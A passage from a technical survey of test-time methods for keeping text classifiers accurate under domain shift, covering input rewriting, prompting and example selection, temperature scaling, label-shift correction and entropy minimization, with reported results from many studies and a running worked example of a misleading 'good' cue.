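Weakening the cue makes more sense than removing it. Suppose that 88% of source texts containing "good" are positive, which matches the invented weight of 2.0, but only 70% of target texts containing it are. On target texts where "good" is the only evidence, a model that follows it is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.88. If a developer sets the word's weight to zero, the model can only guess. Reducing the weight to log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, keeps the 70% accuracy and lowers the confidence to 0.7.

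Estimating the 70% figure requires labelled target text, though, and the new weight would still be an average. It would be too low for "The cast is good" and too high for the walkout sentence. The additive model would still label the walkout sentence positive with a confidence of 0.80, because two uses of "good" at 0.85 each and "left" at −0.3 add up to log-odds of 1.4.

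## Trials of changing the input: rewriting and prompting

Changing the input can work without access to a network's internals or labelled text from the target domain, both of which are needed to weaken a cue inside the network. A developer can reword a review before passing it to a fine-tuned classifier, or change the prompt that contains the review when using a language model. The model stays frozen in both cases.

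### Several versions of one text

Test-time augmentation classifies several versions of a text and combines the answers:

1. A program writes new versions of the text that keep its meaning.
2. The frozen classifier labels the original and every new version.
3. The program averages each label's probability over all the versions and picks the label with the highest average. Alternatively, each version gets one vote.

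The additive classifier gave the walkout sentence a probability of 0.976 for "positive". Suppose it gives four rewrites 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. The average of all five is 0.495, so the label changes to "negative", with a confidence of only 0.505. A majority vote also gives "negative", by four to one.

Averaging the probabilities changes the label by a narrow margin. With one version at 0.976, the other four must average below 0.381 to bring the overall mean under 0.5, and they average 0.375. Averaging the log-odds instead would keep the label positive at 0.58, because log-odds give extreme answers more influence. A vote ignores confidence, so it is the best of the three methods against a single confident error.

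None of these methods helps when the classifier makes the same error on every version. The rewrite "Trailer was solid and the cast is great, still bailed after an hour" keeps the praise in different words, and a classifier that relies on "good" probably relies on "great" too. If each of five versions independently has a 30% chance of a wrong label, majority voting reduces the chance of error to 16%, but if each has a 70% chance, voting raises it to 84%.

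### The main test on frozen classifiers

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested the method on three tasks in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*. For sentiment, they used the BOSS benchmark, with Amazon reviews as the source and the benchmark's three difficult targets. For toxicity, the source was comments on news articles, and the targets were three other collections of toxic and harmless text. The third task was to identify the topic of news articles, and the target was the same articles rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo as social media posts.

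They fine-tuned BERT and T5-Large on each source and prompted a third model, Falcon-7B, with 16 solved examples. Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the new versions using one of two prompts. The first asked for a plain paraphrase. The second, which they call in-context rewriting, showed the model 16 source texts without their labels and asked it to paraphrase the input "as if it was one of the examples", changing details if necessary.

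For comparison, they tried three older ways of altering a text: inserting words, substituting words, and translating it into German and back (back-translation). Every method combined the original with four new versions. The table gives accuracy on the target data, averaged over four runs.

| New versions | BERT, sentiment | BERT, toxicity | BERT, news | T5, sentiment | T5, toxicity | T5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
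| None | 52.05% | 53.88% | 88.57% | 58.09% | 58.83% | 88.99% |
| Word insertion | 51.66% | 53.11% | 88.86% | 56.11% | 57.59% | 89.69% |
| Word substitution | 51.44% | 52.70% | 88.77% | 54.15% | 56.99% | 89.08% |
| Back-translation | 52.41% | 62.11% | 88.53% | 56.60% | 63.40% | 89.13% |
| Paraphrase | 55.24% | 64.67% | 88.97% | 59.01% | 67.20% | 89.98% |
| In-context rewriting | 57.17% | 61.06% | 89.72% | 59.75% | 63.83% | 90.30% |

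In-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy by 5.12 points on sentiment, 7.18 on toxicity and 1.15 on news. Inserting or substituting words lowered accuracy on sentiment and toxicity. Back-translation raised BERT's accuracy by 2.85 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from toxicity, and it lowered T5's accuracy on sentiment.

The plain paraphrase has a higher average gain over the three tasks than in-context rewriting, which O'Brien and colleagues call the best method overall. The average gains are 4.8 points against 4.5 for BERT and 3.4 against 2.7 for T5. In-context rewriting is the best on sentiment and news, but the plain paraphrase does much better on toxicity.

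In-context rewriting did not help Falcon. It lowered accuracy from 46.77% to 43.79% on sentiment and from 59.11% to 58.11% on toxicity. On news, accuracy rose from 25.86% to 27.82%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four topics. Falcon is the largest of the three models, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models gain less. They found no clear relationship between size and gain across three sizes of another model family, Pythia.

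Rewriting did little harm to accuracy on source text. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 90.38% to 90.85%. News was the only case where both fine-tuned models got worse, BERT by about one point and T5 by about three.

On sentiment, BERT's accuracy fell by 38 points between the Amazon reviews and the three targets, and rewriting recovered only 13% of that loss. Rewording probably cannot recover all of the rest, because "neutral" seems to mean something different in tweets than in star ratings.

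The gain was also uneven across labels. In-context rewriting corrected far more of BERT's answers than it made wrong on positive and neutral texts, but slightly fewer on negative texts. This is discouraging for the walkout sentence, which is negative, although O'Brien and colleagues did not look separately at complaints that contain praise.

It is not clear why the source examples help. They were meant to make the target text more like the text the classifier knows. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the Amazon reviews and SST's film-review sentences rose only from 0.329 to 0.345 (out of a possible 1) after rewriting, so the rewrites still looked like film-review sentences. Most of the benefit also came with the first two rewrites.

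### Rewriting only the uncertain inputs

Four calls to a language model for every text are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried rewriting a text only when the classifier's probabilities had high entropy,

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. They chose the threshold on labelled source data, so the rule needs no target labels. It cut the number of rewritten texts by an average of 57.74%.

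The results behind that average varied widely by task. The rule skipped 96% of the news posts, 43% of the sentiment texts and 34% of the toxicity texts. BERT kept 4.33 points of its 5.12-point gain on sentiment, 4.45 of its 7.18-point gain on toxicity and about half of its small gain on news.

The rule can miss confident errors because, with two labels, entropy depends only on confidence. At a confidence of 0.976, entropy is 0.11 nats out of a possible 0.69. With any threshold above 0.11, the system would never generate the four rewrites that could have changed the walkout sentence's label.

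The toxicity results suggest that this happens in practice. The texts that the rule skipped account for the missing 2.73 points. Rewriting would have raised accuracy by about 8 points on those texts, compared with about 7 on the texts that the rule selected, so BERT's low entropy did not indicate that a text needed no rewriting. The rule worked better on sentiment, where the gain from rewriting was about 2 points on the skipped texts and 8 on the selected ones.

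O'Brien and colleagues call for signals other than entropy. One candidate is wording known to cause errors, such as praise followed by "but", which would flag the walkout sentence regardless of the model's confidence.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

A prompt that lets a model change details can also lead it to change the meaning. O'Brien and colleagues built their news test partly because rewriting can easily change a text's sentiment but rarely changes an article's topic. They did not review every post, and they mention that GPT-3.5 Turbo added the hashtag "#Olympics2021" to a much older sports report.

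Rewriting can change an entailment label even more easily, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. For example, a program might rewrite the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" as "Several people are playing soccer". This paraphrase is fair for most purposes, but it no longer entails "Some men are playing a sport". O'Brien and colleagues tested only tasks with a single text.

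Some rewrites that change the meaning would help the classifier. "I disliked the film so much that I left after an hour" states what the walkout sentence only implies, and even a model that counts words might classify it correctly. But a language model that writes this has already inferred the sentiment. If it instead writes "I had to leave after an hour", it removes the best evidence. Either way, the label depends on the language model's interpretation, so it makes sense to ask that model for the label directly.

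O'Brien and colleagues tried that with Stable Beluga 2:

| Target data | Stable Beluga 2 alone | BERT with in-context rewriting | T5 with in-context rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.63% | 57.17% | 59.75% |
| Toxicity | 71.76% | 61.06% | 63.83% |
| News | 80.50% | 89.72% | 90.30% |

On sentiment and news, rewriting inputs with a language model improved a classifier that was already stronger than the language model. On toxicity, rewriting was not worthwhile, because the language model alone did better than either classifier did with rewritten inputs.

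Prompting has since become more competitive with rewriting. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 73% on these same three sentiment targets without any examples, far above what rewriting achieved for BERT or T5. The test sets may have been in its training data, but newer models are stronger. A developer with access to a good language model should first compare its labels with the classifier's on a sample of target text. Rewriting remains useful where the classifier has learned something that is hard to put into a prompt, such as a company's own definition of a complaint.

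### Paraphrasing for language models

Language models can also paraphrase their own inputs. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, with 400 items from each of six benchmarks. They had the model write two, four or six paraphrases of each item and answer each paraphrase, then chose the final answer by vote. They compared this with adding spelling errors and with self-consistency, in which the model answers the unchanged question several times.

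For Haiku, the smallest of the models, paraphrasing raised accuracy over a single answer by 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for spelling errors and 0.9 for self-consistency. Spelling errors helped less than paraphrases even though they made the answers disagree more often (on 37.8% of questions, against 27.4%). Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that variety is useful only if the meaning stays the same, which is consistent with the poor results of word substitution for BERT.

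The only sentiment test used IMDB reviews. The reported spread of results implies that accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.5%, or four more of the 400 reviews classified correctly, and that all three methods did equally well.

Stronger models gained less from paraphrasing. On exam questions in 14 languages, it added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus. Haiku with paraphrases (82.5%) still scored below Sonnet with a single answer (85.5%).

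Kozodoi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of paraphrasing with an economics question that consists only of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible answers. Haiku got the original wrong but got the two paraphrases that said the question was about the quantity sold domestically right. They report that the vote went three to two for the right answer, but the answers they list are three to two against it. The example still shows how a paraphrase can help by making explicit what the original leaves out.

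They did not test a change of domain, and they warn that voting can amplify confidently wrong answers. The share of votes for a label is therefore a poor substitute for a calibrated probability.

### Instructions

With a prompted model, the developer can also change the prompt instead of the text. A natural first attempt is to add an instruction, such as "Ignore praise for the trailer and judge the film as a whole". There is little evidence that this works. In the FLUKE tests described earlier, telling GPT-5 what kind of edit had been made to a text did not help on sentiment.

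In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to follow instructions to ignore or focus on a given cue. They paired instructions to ignore a cue with the correct label, and instructions to focus on it with the label the cue suggests. The trained models followed such instructions on sentiment and NLI tasks, even for some cues absent from training. A developer has to retrain the model, though only once, and the user has to name the misleading cue.

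### Solved examples, and where to take them from

In-context learning means putting a few solved examples in the prompt, and the choice of examples can matter a great deal. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models on MultiNLI, using examples from the same dataset. Phi-4-mini scored 80.7% with 15 examples but gave almost every pair the same label with five or fewer.

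A single example can have a similar effect. Dikaios and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 3B with one pair labelled "neutral". The gap they report between its answers and the true label mix implies that it gave one label to about 94% of all pairs. Its answers were much less one-sided with no example. These failures occurred without any change of domain.

Under a change of domain, the developer usually has many labelled source texts and few or no labelled target texts. One option is to search the source data for the examples most similar to each input. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, analyse when this is better than using random examples from the target domain. For a text x, let η_S(x) be the probability that its correct label is "positive" in the source domain and η_T(x) the same for the target. They measure how well source labels predict target labels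 by

M(x) = max{0, (η_S(x) − ½) / (η_T(x) − ½)}.

If a text such as "It was good for the price" is positive 80% of the time in the source and 60% in the target, M is 3. If it is positive only 40% of the time in the target, the more common label differs between the two domains and M is 0.

Call a classifier's error beyond that of the best possible classifier its excess error. Zhu and colleagues prove that

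excess error on target ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × excess error on source.

κ is a chosen minimum for M, ε is the maximum share of target texts that fall below it, and λ limits how much more or less common any text is in one domain than in the other. With ε = 0.05, λ = 2, κ = 1 and an excess error of 0.03 on the source, the excess error on the target is at most 0.11. They also prove that no method that learns only from source examples can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, which is 0.025 in this case, however many examples it can search.

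Retrieving examples from the source domain is therefore better when the prompt fits only a few examples, the source collection is large, and labels are mostly consistent across the two domains. Otherwise, labelled target examples are safer.

The walkout sentence is negative in both domains, so it does not add to ε. A large enough collection might contain another review by someone who praised the cast and left early, but the search has to find it. A search by shared words could just as well return five positive reviews that contain "good". The theory also assumes that every kind of target text occurs somewhere in the source, but new slang does not.

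### Examples that teach a shortcut

Examples in a prompt can also introduce a cue that the model would otherwise have ignored. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with four solved examples and added a meaningless cue to the examples with one particular label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test sentences with a different label.

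On SST-2, OPT-13B, a language model from 2022, had an accuracy of 96.0%, which fell by 21 points with the word cue and by 34 with the sentence cue. The cues did little harm on their own, since adding them only to the prompt or only to the test sentences mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The model had learned the link between cue and label from four examples.

Tang and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to this, but their figures only partly support the claim. With the cue word, OPT-13B lost an average of 20 points across three sentiment datasets, while the three smaller OPT models lost 6 to 10. With the cue sentence, all four lost 30 to 34 points, and the losses showed no consistent relation to model size.

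Two further results come from conditions closer to real use. In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one of them did more damage than a cue that appeared in four. The models also picked up on style, not just planted words. When the examples with one label were in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, the models treated the style as a sign of that label.

A developer who takes examples from source reviews can easily do the same by accident. If both positive examples contain "good" and neither negative one does, the prompt teaches the rule that fails on the walkout sentence. Adding a complaint that contains "good" would break the pattern. The models in this test are old and were not trained to follow instructions, so current models may be harder to mislead.

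### Explanations for every label

Labels alone don't explain why an example has its label, so a rule based on a superficial cue can fit the examples as well as the right rule. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) adds explanations to the examples. For each of eight solved examples, GPT-4o writes one explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. The model under test then writes a case for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction, and chooses the label with the most valid reasoning. People have to write only one sample explanation per label.

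The table compares prompts that contain only labelled examples with prompts that explain every label. The examples came from SNLI, except in the last column, where they came from ANLI's training data.

| Model | SNLI (source) | HANS | Negation test | ANLI, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 → 90.3% | 88.1 → 88.9% | 76.0 → 78.8% | 61.6 → 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 → 82.7% | 86.9 → 88.4% | 75.4 → 76.6% | 64.1 → 67.1% |
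| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 → 84.0% | 73.1 → 85.4% | 74.3 → 76.1% | 59.5 → 67.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 → 80.5% | 81.0 → 84.5% | 74.2 → 77.7% | 61.3 → 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 → 66.1% | 74.7 → 81.7% | 64.7 → 70.5% | 49.9 → 49.7% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons outside SNLI. Some gains, such as GPT-4o's on HANS, are within the variation between sets of examples, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 12 points on HANS. On SNLI, four of the five models got worse, Gemini 1.5 Pro by 7 points. Honda and Oka suggest that simply following the patterns in the examples works well on text of the same kind, and that the generated explanations make the model less likely to follow those patterns.

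Much of the benefit comes from reasoning of any sort. With the plain examples and only "Let's think step by step" added, GPT-4o reached 66.0% on the third round of ANLI, about 70% of the way from 61.6% to 67.7%. Asking it to consider the reasons for each label, without showing it how, did not improve accuracy further. Models that reason before they answer may therefore already have most of this gain.

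Honda and Oka also searched up to 44,000 labelled pairs for a varied set of examples similar to each input. With these examples, GPT-4o scored 85.4% on HANS and 61.2% on the third round of ANLI, slightly below its results with eight random examples.

Gains on tests built to mislead models, such as HANS and ANLI, may not carry over to ordinary text from a new domain. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied methods designed for one of these problems to the other and found little transfer. The relationship between the two kinds of robustness was roughly neutral for LLaMA2-7b, negative for LLaMA2-13b and positive for Mixtral.

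With GPT-4o, explaining every label costs almost five times as much per pair as a plain prompt and takes 1.8 seconds instead of 0.4. It also causes some new errors. In one set of 100 ANLI pairs, GPT-4o misclassified seven that it had classified correctly when it explained only one label, and in three of these it had used knowledge from outside the premise. Honda and Oka measured only accuracy, so models may be as confident as before on the pairs they still get wrong.

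## Trials of correcting the output probabilities

Output correction adjusts only the label probabilities, leaving the text and the network unchanged. It needs no second model and adds almost no computation. But it uses only the classifier's own scores, which don't show whether a reviewer used "good" as an overall judgment or as a concession.

### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Temperature scaling adds a divisor T to the softmax formula:

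p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_i / T).

Developers choose the temperature T that maximizes the average log-probability of the correct labels in a labelled sample. The method assumes that all the model's scores are inflated by one factor, and that this factor is the same in the target domain.

With two labels, dividing the scores by T divides the log-odds by T. The additive classifier scores the walkout sentence at 3.7, so T = 2 gives 1.85 and lowers the confidence from 0.976 to 0.864. The label stays positive for any T. Raising T moves the probability toward 0.5 but never below it, so no T can reach the correct value in the target domain, which was 0.43.

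A single factor T also works poorly when the model exaggerates the log-odds of some texts more than others. In the source domain, the walkout sentence should have log-odds of 1.7, so a T of 2.2 would correct it. "The cast is good" has log-odds of 2.0 and needs no correction, but the same T lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.71.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how fitting the temperature on data from a different source than the test questions affects the expected calibration error (ECE). They gave four language models multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general knowledge. They fitted the temperature either on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, or on questions from the same collection as the test. The table gives the ECE.

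| Model | No correction | T from Alpaca | T from the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature from Alpaca made two of the four models worse and hardly helped Mistral. The task was question answering, so the figures don't apply directly to sentiment or NLI.

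*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* fits a separate temperature to labelled text from each of several domains, then learns to predict a temperature for each new text. The predicted temperatures were close to the fitted ones on new samples from the same domains.

### Correcting for a new label mix

If complaints become more common, any given text is more likely to be a complaint than it was before. With p for the source domain and q for the target, the correction is

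new odds = old odds × [q(positive) / q(negative)] / [p(positive) / p(negative)].

This is exact under pure label shift.

Suppose half the source reviews are positive but only 20% of the target reviews are. Correcting for this divides the odds of a positive label by four, which lowers the walkout sentence's probability from 0.976 to 0.91. The sentence is still misclassified, and it would be unless fewer than 2.4% of the target reviews were positive. The same correction does change less confident labels, and every text that the model had scored between 0.5 and 0.8 becomes negative.

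This correction can repair wrong labels, which a temperature cannot. But it subtracts the same amount from every text's log-odds, so it never changes their order. The classifier gives the walkout sentence, a complaint, higher log-odds (3.7) than "The cast is good" (2.0), so any correction large enough to turn the complaint negative also turns "The cast is good" negative.

Developers rarely know the target mix, but they can estimate it from unlabelled text by expectation-maximization (EM):

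1. Assume the source mix.
2. Correct every text's probabilities for the assumed mix.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the texts, and take the result as the new assumed mix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mix stops changing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a calibrated model with a balanced source domain gives every text a positive-class probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. In the target domain, 30% of the texts get 0.9. The average probability, which estimates the share of positive texts, is 0.34 at first, then 0.28, and settles at 0.25. This is correct because if a quarter of the texts are positive, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of all texts get 0.9. The correction lowers the 0.9 probabilities to 0.75.

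The same procedure does harm when a cue has changed but the mix of positive and negative reviews has not. Suppose half the target reviews are positive, as in the source, but 40% of the negative ones now score 0.9, up from 10%, because their authors begin with praise. In total, 65% of the reviews then score 0.9. This looks like a rise in positive reviews, so EM estimates that 69% are positive and raises the 0.9 scores to 0.95. In fact, 31% of the reviews with that score are negative.

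### Treating the cue as part of the label

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extended the method to cues. Let z record a nuisance feature, such as whether the text contains "good". The classifier learns to predict the pair (y, z), and the correction applies to pairs:

q(y, z | x) ∝ p(y, z | x) · q(y, z) / p(y, z).

Summing over z gives the probability of each label. EM estimates the new frequencies of the pairs from unlabelled text, as it did for the labels alone. The assumption is now weaker because the link between "good" and the label may change, as long as texts with a given label and value of z look the same in both domains.

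In the running example, 88% of source texts containing "good" are positive, but only half of such target texts are, so the correction subtracts 2.0 from the log-odds. This lowers a calibrated model's score for the walkout sentence from 1.7 to −0.3, which is correctly negative. The additive classifier's score falls from 3.7 to 1.7 and stays positive because the classifier counted "good" twice. Sun and colleagues likewise found that they had to calibrate the classifier before applying the correction.

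The results on text do not show a benefit from adapting to the target mix. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, average accuracy was 82.6% with adaptation and 82.7% for an ordinary model. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments and the cue is whether a comment concerns a minority group, average accuracy was 85.0% with adaptation and 88.0% for an ordinary model.

MultiNLI's training and test sets have nearly the same mix of pairs, so the method had nothing to correct. On CivilComments, the most common pair was even more common in the test set, which favoured the ordinary model. Neither dataset tests a large change in the link between the cue and the label. Sun and colleagues created such changes in two vision tasks, coloured digits and chest X-rays, where their method beat both ordinary models and models trained to ignore the cue.

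They also report that accuracy on the worst combination of label and cue in MultiNLI rose from 68.6% to 76.3%. That gain came from a training objective that balances the combinations, without the EM step, so it does not show that correcting a frozen model works. The whole method requires a developer to choose the cue in advance and mark it in the training data. In a preliminary experiment, results on the worst combinations stayed good when up to 90% of those marks were missing.

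### Single-pass models when the mix changes

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026), Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested label-mix correction on single-pass models like those Delaunay studied. They compared three of these models, two of their underlying language models and two trained classifiers on five datasets, including financial sentiment and hate speech. They changed the label mix by resampling the test items, so the method's assumption held by design.

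A model that has never seen labelled examples of a task has no class proportions from training data to start from, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on unlabelled text instead. For Jev, a commercial model, this gave an estimated neutral share of 41% for the financial sentences, although 59.5% were neutral.

EM from that starting point lowered Jev's ECE under a changed mix by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Starting from the true source mix raised the ECE above its uncorrected level on both tasks for every model without task training, probably because EM then treats the model's own bias against "neutral" as a change in the data.

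Most of the miscalibration did not come from the changed mix. On the original hate-speech test set, Jev gave 45.5% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. EM alone reduced its ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Using labelled examples to fit a temperature and an added constant for each label, then applying EM, reduced it to 0.071. But those examples came from the same dataset as the test items, and a developer working in a new domain usually has no such examples.

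Temperature scaling alone was fragile even under this mild shift. The ECE of the scaled probabilities rose more than that of the raw probabilities in 31 of 35 combinations of system and dataset.

Multiplying the probabilities by a factor cannot correct an error when the right label has a probability of exactly zero. Jev gave the right label zero probability on 0.4% to 7% of the test items, depending on the dataset.

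### Recentring a prompted model's answers

A prompted language model may favour a label before it has read the text. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists three such biases: towards the commonest label among the solved examples, towards the most recent one, and towards particular answer words. Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They replace the text with something empty of content, such as "N/A" or nothing at all, and record the label probabilities. With p̂ for the average over three such inputs, the correction in the form given by *Beyond Performance* (2024) is

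corrected p_j ∝ p_j / p̂_j.

If the prompt gives "N/A" a 0.7 probability of being positive, the correction relabels texts between 0.5 and 0.7 as "negative". The walkout sentence, at 0.976, would fall only to 0.945. Like the correction for the label mix, this method adds the same constant to every text's log-odds, so it can change doubtful labels but not how the texts rank by probability.

"N/A" is not always a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards "entailment", apparently because the two texts were identical and triggered the word-overlap shortcut. Dividing by the resulting probabilities would add a bias instead of removing one.

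Later methods take the reference from the target text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) combines random words from the unlabelled texts into many strings and averages the model's predictions for them. According to *TriCalRAG* (2026), *Batch Calibration* uses the average prediction over a batch of real texts. The centred accuracy that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for NLI is based on the same idea.

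An average over real texts also reflects the true label mix, so two corrections can move the same prediction in opposite directions. Suppose a well-behaved model meets a target domain with 20% positive reviews, and its average prediction is 0.2. Label-mix correction treats the low average as a property of the reviews and divides the odds of "positive" by four. Recentring treats it as model bias and multiplies the odds by four. A review at 0.3 falls to 0.10 under the first method and rises to 0.63 under the second. The average prediction alone isn't enough to determine which method is right, but a small labelled sample from the target domain would be.

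Tests by Iqbal and colleagues show how much a bad reference can worsen results. On financial sentiment and hate speech, recentring with empty inputs lowered F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points for every model that had no task training. Jev's ECE on financial sentiment rose from 0.107 to 0.472. On the other three datasets, recentring changed F1 by at most 2.7 points, with one exception.

### Training the model to be more certain

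Entropy minimization goes further and changes the model itself. The best-known version, *Tent* (2020), comes from computer vision. It classifies a batch of n unlabelled target inputs and adjusts a few weights to reduce the average entropy of the predictions:

L = (1/n) Σ H(p_i),

where H is the same entropy that O'Brien and colleagues used to choose which texts to rewrite.

These weights scale and shift the signals in the network's normalization layers. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) explain the motive in *WISE-ATTA*: many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. For such inputs, restoring the confidence is harmless and can help the model adapt.

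Confident misclassification is the opposite case. With two labels, log-odds s and probability p of "positive", a small step that lowers the entropy of one text changes s in proportion to

s · p(1 − p).

This has the same sign as s, so each text pushes the model further towards the label it already has. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82. At 0.976, it still has about 40% of its maximum strength, and for the walkout sentence it is towards the wrong label.

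A text's label can change only through weights it shares with other texts. If the model correctly labels many other walkout reviews as negative, lowering their entropy strengthens "left after an hour" as negative evidence, and the model may then label the walkout sentence negative too. If "good" mostly occurs in texts that the model labels positive, rightly or wrongly, the weight of "good" grows instead. In the additive classifier, that weight would rise from 2.0, when it should have been zero.

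A model can also minimize the loss by labeling every text positive with a probability of 1, which gives an entropy of zero but makes the model useless. Researchers call this collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies inflating all the scores and pushing every prediction towards one dominant label as two ways to lower the entropy without learning anything. *RDumb* (2023) reproduced collapse with a two-label linear classifier on artificial data. Accuracy first improved, then fell as the classifier began to use random noise to reach high confidence.

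Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, analysed collapse in models that match images with text. They prove that once every item in a batch has the same top label, that label's average probability is at least exp(−L), or about 0.90 when L is 0.1. The inequality holds for any classifier, but their explanation of how a batch comes to share a top label is specific to vision. Corrupted images produce similar internal vectors, so the same label ranks first for all of them.

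### Entropy minimization on text

In an early trial, *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, Singh and Ortega (2022) used DistilBERT to recognize toxic comments in CivilComments. For each comment, they generated 20 altered versions, averaged the predictions, and updated the model to lower the entropy of the average. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.7%, and to 95.2% when they discarded versions whose predictions differed too much from the others.

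Averaging the versions alone, with the model frozen, produced 1.1 points of that gain. In the group of comments with the lowest accuracy, accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 55.3%, and adapting to each comment took 10 seconds on four GPUs.

Models did badly over longer sequences of changing domains. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested question-answering models on sequences of 7 or 11 datasets with noisy, foreign-language and unfamiliar text, and the models kept adapting from one dataset to the next. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, for XLM-RoBERTa and for a version trained to be more robust.

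| Method | Average of six sequences | Worst sequence | Robust version, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.2 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Tent | 26.8 | 8.3 | 43.0 |
| OIL | 38.7 | 28.1 | 46.5 |
| SAR | 52.1 | 50.4 | 55.3 |
| CTTA-T | 55.9 | 53.9 | 59.4 |

Tent halved the average score. It scored 36.0, 19.7 or 8.3 on the same 11 datasets depending on their order, so a developer could not have predicted the drop from the data alone. *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) had found that OIL, which trains one copy of the model on the predictions of another, was less sensitive to its settings than earlier methods.

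SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), updates only on inputs with low entropy and restores the original weights when the average entropy becomes suspiciously small. This prevented most of the damage, but SAR still scored below the unadapted model. Only Liu and colleagues' method beat the unadapted model, by less than two points. It checks whether predictions stay the same when it randomly switches off parts of the network, and it repeatedly resets some weights to their original values.

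Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a sequence of sentiment datasets, where it was 2.5 points more accurate than the unadapted model and 4.3 points more accurate than SAR. Two entropy-based methods were less accurate than the unadapted model, SAR by about 1.8 points and REM by about 4.3.

SAR's filter keeps the inputs on which the model is most certain, including those it confidently misclassifies. When Liu and colleagues filtered by confidence in their own method, performance was worse than without a filter. They attribute this to overconfident wrong predictions under domain shift.

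### Findings from images, web agents and speech

Most of the work from 2026 is on other kinds of data. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examined a vision-language model on 168 questions that it answered correctly until the researchers corrupted the images. The model then scored its wrong answers above the correct ones by an average margin of 0.258, so raising its confidence would have reinforced the errors.

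Falling entropy does not show that a model is improving. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) used entropy minimization to update a vision-language model while it carried out tasks on websites. The entropy fell about tenfold in every run on both benchmarks. On one benchmark, the number of completed tasks dropped from 61 to between 23 and 36, and the model increasingly gave up after a single step. On the other, the success rate stayed about the same.

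How well a correction works also depends on the kind of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), also on vision, found that updating normalization layers works well against image corruption such as noise but is less competitive on other shifts. A review that praises the cast before condemning the film is more like those other shifts than like image corruption.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from speech recognition. In *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived the correct form of the loss for models that generate text word by word. This loss improved the speech recognizer Whisper across more than 20 domains, including background noise and unfamiliar accents. They adapted the model to each recording separately and then restored its weights, so errors could not accumulate. For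 language models, *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) cites work in favor of a different signal, how well the model predicts the words of the text.

Resetting less often requires a way to detect collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that this is hard without labels, because a model that gives nearly every input the same label may have collapsed or may be correctly classifying a stream dominated by one class. In its tests on images, mistaking correct predictions for collapse did little harm, and lowering the threshold so that false alarms triggered more resets even improved performance.

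## Trials of abstaining on doubtful inputs

In selective prediction, a classifier labels an input only when a score, usually the model's confidence, passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. The model's weights do not change.

### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe such a system:

coverage = answered texts / all texts,

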